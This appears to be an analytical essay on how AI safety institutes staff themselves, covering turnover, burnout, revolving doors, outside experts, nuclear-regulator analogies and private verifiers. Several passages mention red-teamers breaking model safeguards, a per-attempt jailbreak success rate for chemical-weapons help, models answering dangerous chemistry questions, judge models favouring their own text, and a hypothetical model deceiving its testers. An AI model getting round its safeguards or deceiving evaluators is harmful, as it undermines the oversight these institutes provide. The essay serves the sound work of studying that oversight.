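AISI has also had plenty of turnover at the top. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founding members, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, replaced founding director Oliver Ilott in autumn 2025. Beaumont returned to GCHQ the following summer, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names de Zoete as his successor. Leung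 gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. Irving left after about two years, for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation in California.

AISI has had three directors in about three years, but it has kept in touch with most of the people who left. Ilott was promoted to a more senior government AI job and was helping to recruit a new director in June 2026. Leung became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and Irving has stayed on as an adviser. De Zoete had helped set up the institute. By contrast, CAISSI's director in April was gone before he could have learned much worth passing on.

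This probably preserves something valuable, because colleagues depend on leading researchers more than an organisation chart shows. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 leading academic scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss should be smaller when someone moves to California, because they can still answer questions, but a part-time adviser will not be in the room when a junior researcher misreads a result.

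AISI would like its next leaders to stay longer. Its advert for a director set a minimum of three years, though only as a non-binding expectation. Its funding has lasted through a change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department. Irving found that government rules got in the way less over time because good results earned AISI more freedom. His account suggests that AISI can build a reputation within government that does not depend on any one person, although the September dispute over access to models showed that it also needs goodwill in Washington.

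### Burnout

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the situation, reported that several AISI employees had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had sought professional counselling. These sources blamed the intense testing before each new release and watching AI spread and improve faster than expected. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?") (Lee, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, summarises the report.

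This is weak evidence about how common burnout is at AISI. In an organisation of 200 people, "several" could mean 2% or 10%, and many ordinary workplaces have several people on leave for such reasons. But the causes are plausible. AI companies decide when to release their models, so AISI cannot spread its testing evenly over the year, and some of its staff spend their days trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for mass murder. ONR treats excessive hours as a warning sign in a nuclear licensee because tired people miss things.

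Higher salaries would do little about either cause. More staff would help, because managers could let people rest after a major evaluation without leaving the next one short of people. AISI could use its additional money to hire them, but in late November its careers page listed no open technical roles. It may already have filled its posts, or it may not yet have decided how to spend the money.

### Tours of duty and the revolving door

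Some AISI staff see their jobs as a tour of duty before they return to a company or a university. This turnover helps an institute stay up to date when knowledge ages quickly, because someone who trained models at OpenAI last year knows things that a civil servant with ten years' experience does not. But when staff leave, they take their knowledge of the institute's past mistakes with them. Japan's rotation of nuclear officials before Fukushima had the same drawback without the advantage, because the officials were not experts when they arrived.

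*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, 2022) measures the effects of sudden staff turnover by comparing Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party led to the replacement of many municipal staff, including in schools, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. That is a small effect, and teaching is not much like testing AI models, but the comparison isolates the disruption unusually well. The turnover in these towns resembles what happened at CAISSI more than it resembles a planned tour of duty, where everyone knows the leaving date in advance.

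Tours of duty may also become shorter without anyone intending it. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More regulators left for the private sector during booms, and their time in regulation had shortened over the years, especially for the best educated. An AI institute in 2026 employs highly educated people during an enormous boom, so it should expect the same problem.

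A common worry about the revolving door is that regulators will go easy on the companies they hope to join. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other potential employers. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less.

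However, a regulator's staff can also impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues examined 284 of the SEC's fraud cases in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Enforcement was generally tougher when the SEC's lawyers later left for private law firms, although some groups of lawyers showed signs of leniency. Enforcement was probably tougher because law firms want people who have shown they can win.

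Which result applies to an AI institute probably depends on the job. A tester who breaks a company's safeguards in six hours has shown a skill that the company will pay for, so doing the job well also helps the tester's career. A reviewer who reads a confidential safety case is more like the patent examiner. If the reviewer decides not to pursue a doubtful assumption, the company benefits and hardly anyone else will ever know. An institute should therefore worry more about its reviewers than about its red team, and have a second person check the reviewers' work.

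Governments can also restrict the jobs staff take after leaving. In the United States, officials paid above a certain level may not lobby their former agency for a year. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022) that federal salaries cluster just below that level, which suggests that some regulators give up a raise to avoid the restriction. If an AI institute banned its researchers from working for any AI company for a year after leaving, they would miss about three generations of models, and many of the best candidates would not apply.

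A narrower rule would have smaller drawbacks. A researcher negotiating a job with a company could stop working on that company's models at once, and a new recruit could stay away from a former employer's models for a year. The second restriction would sacrifice some expertise, because a recruit from OpenAI is the person most likely to spot what is missing from an OpenAI safety report. The recruit could still tell colleagues what to ask without deciding whether the answers were acceptable.

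People who never leave can also become too comfortable with the companies they examine. Short, Toffel and Hugill found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. An institute can limit this without losing anyone by assigning each person to a different company every year or two. AISI probably has enough general testers to rotate them, but if only one of its staff can interpret a training record, that person will have to examine every company's.

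## Using outside experts without depending on them

An institute that cannot hire an expert full-time can sometimes engage one part-time. A virologist who would not leave her university might still work for an institute two weeks a year, which could be enough if it has only three or four questions about viruses.

Someone inside the institute still has to choose the virologist, ask her the right question and judge her answer. For example, one developer tested 40 volunteers and found no significant sign that its model helps people make biological weapons. An institute without a biologist might ask a virology professor whether the laboratory task was a fair substitute for making a weapon, and she might correctly say yes. But if nobody asked her about the number of volunteers, the institute would have an expert's approval for a study too small to detect the danger.

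Writing a good question for outside experts takes some knowledge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that a test of dangerous capabilities measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Whoever commissions the test must therefore decide who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model might remove. An outside scientist can advise on each of these decisions but may know little about the threats that worry the government.

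### The IAEA's rules on outside advice

GSG-12, the IAEA's 2018 guide on staffing, has an appendix on outside experts that replaced a separate 2013 guide, GSG-4. In the appendix, the IAEA applies the term "intelligent customer" to the regulator itself. The regulator should know enough to notice a problem, decide whether it needs help, supervise the expert, and evaluate and use the advice.

A regulator may seek outside help to handle an unexpected workload or a special project, get a second opinion, or build up its own skills. It may also permanently outsource some activities that are complex, specialised or rare. But the IAEA's minimum is that the regulator should have adequate competence of its own in every core function. For example, it can hire someone to model an earthquake, but some of its own staff should understand earthquakes.

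An outside expert should be at least as well qualified as the regulator's own staff who do similar work. The regulator can judge individuals by their past work and by recommendations from other experts, and academics by their publications. These signs are indirect, but a regulator with no experts of its own in the field has little else to go on. Once the work is finished, the regulator should use its evaluation of that work to decide whether to hire the expert again. It can gradually learn whom to trust this way, but only if it evaluates the work well.

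The IAEA says regulators should eliminate actual conflicts of interest and manage potential and perceived ones. Its examples of possible conflicts include owning shares in the industry, advising a licensee on a closely related issue, and doing research with interested parties. Few leading AI researchers would avoid all three. Many have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or rely on one for research funding.

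Under the IAEA's GSR Part 1, a regulator that can get advice only from people with conflicting interests must monitor the advisory process and examine the advice carefully for bias. The regulator therefore needs more in-house expertise when independent experts are scarce, but that is also when such expertise is hardest to find.

During the work, the regulator's staff should supervise the expert without steering them towards a particular answer. They should also supervise the expert's contacts with the licensee, who could mistake a consultant's casual remark for an official demand. The regulator should record how it dealt with differences of opinion, and it remains fully responsible for the decision.

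### Inside the regulator, beside it or under contract

Canada keeps its technical experts inside the regulator. The IAEA's reference report on technical support organisations, which uses data from 2015, lists 280 permanent staff in the Canadian support branch. The regulator can consult them without a tender or a contract, and they already know its procedures. But they don't compete for the work, so they must make a special effort to keep their knowledge current. The branch spent only 3% to 5% of its budget on research. The research office inside the American nuclear regulator spent 55%, so such a low share isn't typical of in-house experts. Japan's regulator brought its support body in-house in 2014.

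France had a dedicated public body, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), with 1,624 permanent staff on safety work. It spent 41% of its budget on research. The IAEA thinks a support organisation of this kind should manage itself, because scientists who choose their own research are more likely to find problems the regulator hasn't asked about. It concedes that maintaining a research capability costs more.

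Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, buys much of its technical support. It used a framework contract, and in 2015 one of its suppliers was Amec Foster Wheeler, an engineering company whose regulatory support unit spent 10% of its budget on research. The contract let ONR buy just the help it needed and change suppliers if the work was poor. But an engineering company usually also has customers in the industry that ONR regulates, and much of what its staff learn from an assessment stays with them rather than with ONR.

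The IAEA proposes that a support organisation serving both the regulator and the industry use separate analyses, people, equipment and tools for each. It admits that separate equipment and tools are often impossible, since there may be only one reliable computer code for a particular calculation. The organisation should then at least have different people use the code independently. If the code is wrong, though, both sides will get the same wrong answer and be reassured by their agreement.

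### The French merger

A law of 21 May 2024, whose title refers to the revival of the nuclear industry, merged France's separate body, IRSN, with the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). The new Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) started work on 1 January 2025 with five commissioners and more than 2,000 staff, according to ASNR (2025). IRSN had about 1,600 employees and ASN about 500 officials, according to an Assemblée nationale record.

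The reform also moved the yearly production of 1.5 million badges that measure workers' radiation exposure from IRSN to France's atomic energy commission, so that the new regulator does not sell a safety service to companies it inspects.

Supporters thought that one body would be stronger and easier for the public to understand. One argued in the Assemblée nationale that the experts would also gain independence, since IRSN had been under government supervision and would now belong to an independent authority. ASN's president told parliament's science and technology office that a single body could react faster. He replied to the main objection by saying that the board alone takes the decisions and has no part in the expert work (OPECST, 2023).

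Trade unions were among those who objected to the merger. CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* maintains that whoever takes a decision should not control the assessment of the risk. An expert in a separate institute can tell the regulator something inconvenient and publish it, whereas an expert inside the regulator reports to managers who will have to defend the decision, and might soften a conclusion without being asked. The old system was not obviously failing, either. *Relance du nucléaire*, Rapin's 2023 report for the Senate's finance committee, found a consensus on the quality of IRSN's work and on its position in the system.

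Both sides accepted that expert assessment and decision-making should stay separate, but disagreed about whether that required two organisations. Parliament was worried enough to insist on seeing ASNR's internal rules. According to OPECST, the Senate added this requirement despite the government's reluctance, the Assembly removed it, and a joint committee restored it. ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024* says the board adopted the rules in January 2025, partly to clarify where expert assessment ends and decision-making begins.

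It is too early to say who was right. ASNR (2026) reported that it had set up a single crisis centre and settled how it would publish expert opinions in its first year. In a decision of July 2026, ASNR (2026) was still trying to manage the organisation as a whole while strictly separating the two processes, and in an opinion on its resources the same year, ASNR (2026) said it was still working towards stable operation. Published opinions will help outsiders see when the board overrules its experts, but they will be less help in detecting whether the experts have become more reluctant to criticise, because a milder opinion might also mean that the plants have become safer.

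The merged regulator still needs to be an intelligent customer. La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reports that in October 2026 it was looking for an independent firm to review the environmental impact study for two reactors that the power company EDF plans to build at Gravelines.

### Who can help an AI institute

AI institutes are much smaller than ASNR, so they have more reason to use outside experts. Each way of doing so leaves some work that the institute cannot delegate.

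| Source of help | What the institute gains | Who usually pays | Where interests conflict | Skill the institute must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators | Tests it could not build itself | The institute | Evaluators may also sell to developers | Specifying tests and rechecking results |
| Academic panels | Breadth, and warnings from outside government | Public bodies and universities | Research may depend on companies' money or models | Turning a warning into an investigation |
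| Company secondees | Recent knowledge of how developers train models | The company, the institute or both | Secondees expect to go back | Knowing which advice to discount |
| Other countries' institutes | Shared tests and rare skills | Each government | National interest | Rerunning another institute's tests |
| Licensed private verifiers | More testing than the government could staff | The developer | Verifiers want repeat business | Licensing verifiers and checking a sample of their work |
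| AI models as reviewers | Speed | The institute | The model's maker may be under review | Comparing the model with human experts |

### Scale's chemistry test

On 28 October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. It was the first product of a research agreement Scale signed in February 2025 with the centre now called CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag explains in *Introducing DualChem* (2026) that CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories, while Scale contributed its expertise in building tests.

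This was a sensible division of labour. CAISSI got 600 questions written by chemists and reviewed by people with doctorates, which would have been hard to produce on a budget of $10 million a year. The arrangement also cost CAISSI little, because American law lets an agency contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but forbids it to pay the company. Scale got a government partner and publicity. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects.

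Scale also builds tests for private companies. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale. The IAEA's list of conflicts includes financial ties to the industry. CAISI would need to be able to check how Scale scored Meta's models, although the tie does not mean that Scale favoured anyone.

CAISSI also has to work out what the results mean. Sehwag reports that the models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. The improvement is large, but these people already knew some chemistry, so it is weak evidence about complete beginners. An in-house chemist would ask what the people without a model could use, because a model adds less for someone who has a search engine and a textbook. They would also ask how well a correct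 answer predicts success in a laboratory.

Another finding is that models often answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale had deliberately chosen questions that an honest chemist might ask, so a model that refused them all would score perfectly for caution but be useless to a student. Whether the models answered too often depends on how much harm the answers could do and how many honest users a refusal would hurt, and the government has to weigh those itself. Scale's head of policy agrees that the government must analyse the findings and make the policy decisions.

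A test bought from a supplier also becomes less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer reveal much about what new models can do, and that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks. An institute that cannot tell which tasks are still informative might keep paying for a test that every new model passes. Institutes should also obtain the questions and the marking scheme so that they can repeat the test without the supplier.

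### Europe's contracts and scientific panel

The EU AI Office decided early to buy some of the tests it needs. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, equal to about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. It offered separate contracts for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The contracts let the office use specialists it could not recruit on EU salaries, but many of the organisations best placed to bid also work with AI developers. The office must specify what it wants in enough detail to notice if a contractor relabels a general-purpose test as one designed for the contract.

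It can also call on the scientific panel created by the EU AI Act, which can have up to 60 experts. They must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal alert, and the Commission may then demand documents or test the model. The Commission still makes the decision, as the IAEA would recommend. National authorities can consult the panel too, and may have to pay a fee.

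Such a panel covers more subjects than any institute could staff, and a professor with a permanent job can displease the Commission without risking that job. But its members have other work, and they mostly study models without access to the developer's internal information. If the panel warned that a new model could deceive its testers, the AI Office would need someone who knew which training records to request from the developer and how to read them.

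### Secondees and sister institutes

Someone seconded from a company could help with those training records. A person who trained a leading model last month knows things not in any published paper, and an institute would not have to match their salary if their employer kept paying it.

In 2013 the UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help draft tax laws. When those staff returned, the firms could advise clients on how to use the same laws to pay less tax. An engineer on loan from an AI company could similarly return knowing what the institute tests for and which tricks it has not noticed.

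Nuclear licensees use embedded contractors, but they can choose ones who had no part in designing the plant being judged. An AI institute judges the products of a handful of companies. A secondee from one of them should not assess that company's models, and the other companies would object to a competitor's employee reading their confidential safety cases. Secondees could still teach and do general research, which is useful but leaves the institute short of people to assess models. In the United States, the main law on such exchanges lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profit organisations but not from ordinary companies.

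Other governments' institutes are safer partners. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share research results and information on models' abilities, and might exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Both institutes deal with the same models, so there is little point in each inventing every test. Nuclear regulators cooperate for the same reason. The IAEA describes how South Korea's support organisation sent staff to the regulator of the United Arab Emirates, which was building Korean reactors. The Korean experts knew the design, but they came from the country selling it.

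American officials are in a similar position with American AI models. They know the developers best, and their government wants those developers to succeed. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which showed that an ally can stop helping for reasons unrelated to safety.

Agreement between institutes can also mislead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's testing software. This makes their work easier to share and compare. But if Inspect had a fault that stopped models from starting a test task, three institutes could all wrongly report that a model is harmless. Each institute needs someone who can read another's test logs and, for the most important results, repeat the test with different software.

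### Private verifiers

Some people would hand most testing to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. The government would define the acceptable outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to find good ways to achieve them. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer.)

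Britain is taking smaller steps in this direction. In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, the government aims to turn a young market into a profession and sets out an £11 million fund for new techniques. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would go further by having AISI help define the standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure and the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Government departments would then have a list of trusted suppliers. They admit that AISI would need a wider mandate and must not overstretch its technical staff.

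Supervising a market also takes skilled people, who must write the standard and notice when a certified firm's work gets worse. A bad standard could do widespread harm, because every certified firm would follow it and miss the same danger.

### AI models as reviewers

An institute could also ask an AI model to read safety reports or mark test results. Evaluators already use models as judges because no human team could read hundreds of thousands of answers, but a model may lack expertise in the subject. *SciHazard* (2026), a paper on measuring dangerous scientific answers, argues that common automated judges have this weakness and rely on superficial features of the wording, so their scores can differ widely from the real risk. The paper proposes its own scoring method, which gives its authors a reason to stress the weaknesses of others. Still, the criticism is plausible, because an answer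 can sound sinister without being useful to a criminal, or supply a missing step in the tone of a textbook.

The best models come from the companies under review. Llama Guard, one of the judges that *SciHazard* discusses, is Meta's, so an institute that used it on Meta's models would be grading them with the company's own software. Models may also be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models tended to rate their own text higher than other text that human judges considered equally good. And an institute that used OpenAI's service to read Anthropic's safety case would be sending Anthropic's secrets to a competitor.

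An institute can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which solves the confidentiality problem, although the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. It can also have models from different companies check the same report. Either way, it needs human experts to review a sample independently to see where the models go wrong. Planted errors would also be useful, since a model can be tested on a thousand flawed safety cases, far more than a human reviewer would tolerate.

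### A small public core or a public laboratory

The case for keeping only a small core of experts in government is that private testers can do more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an American security company, listed 17 tests and reports on 78 models in November 2026. Private firms can charge developers, so they can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. Several competing firms would probably also use more varied methods than one institute. The government would need perhaps 20 or 30 excellent people to set the questions, choose the testers and recheck some of the results.

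The case for testing mainly inside government rests partly on speed and secrecy. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and a department can easily take longer than that to sign a contract. Some tests also depend on secret intelligence about weapons. More importantly, people who only read reports may gradually lose the ability to question them. For example, Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success. Someone who has spent months breaking safeguards is likely to see at once that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

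The best evidence on the choice comes from other industries and mostly concerns who hires the tester. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a period in the early 1970s when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers.

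Competition between testers can make this worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, examined vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. An AI developer could shop around for a lenient verifier in the same way, which is a serious problem for any scheme that lets developers choose their own verifier.

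Medical devices allow a more direct comparison between public and private review. In Europe, manufacturers choose and pay private bodies to certify new devices, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration reviews them. Thomas Hwang, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2016 that 27% of the devices approved first in Europe later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. This favours public review, but not conclusively, because European law also demanded less evidence at the time and manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first.

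The Gujarat experiment suggests that private testers can be honest if the company being tested does not choose or pay them. A government could apply this to AI by collecting a fee from developers, choosing the testers itself and rechecking some of their work.

The public core that does this rechecking can be small, but its members have to be about as good as the people they check. Suppose a private firm writes 50 reports a year and ten of them wrongly call a model safe. If the government repeats five evaluations chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the ten. If its testers notice only 60% of such errors, the chance of catching at least one falls to 48%.

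A government should also be more willing to buy results that it can easily check. If a hacker breaks a model's safeguards, the institute can repeat the attack to confirm that it works, even if a rival company paid the hacker. Gray Swan already collects attacks through public competitions, and an institute could pay outsiders for each new weakness they find. It should be most reluctant to buy a report that nobody found a weakness, because that result is harder to check.
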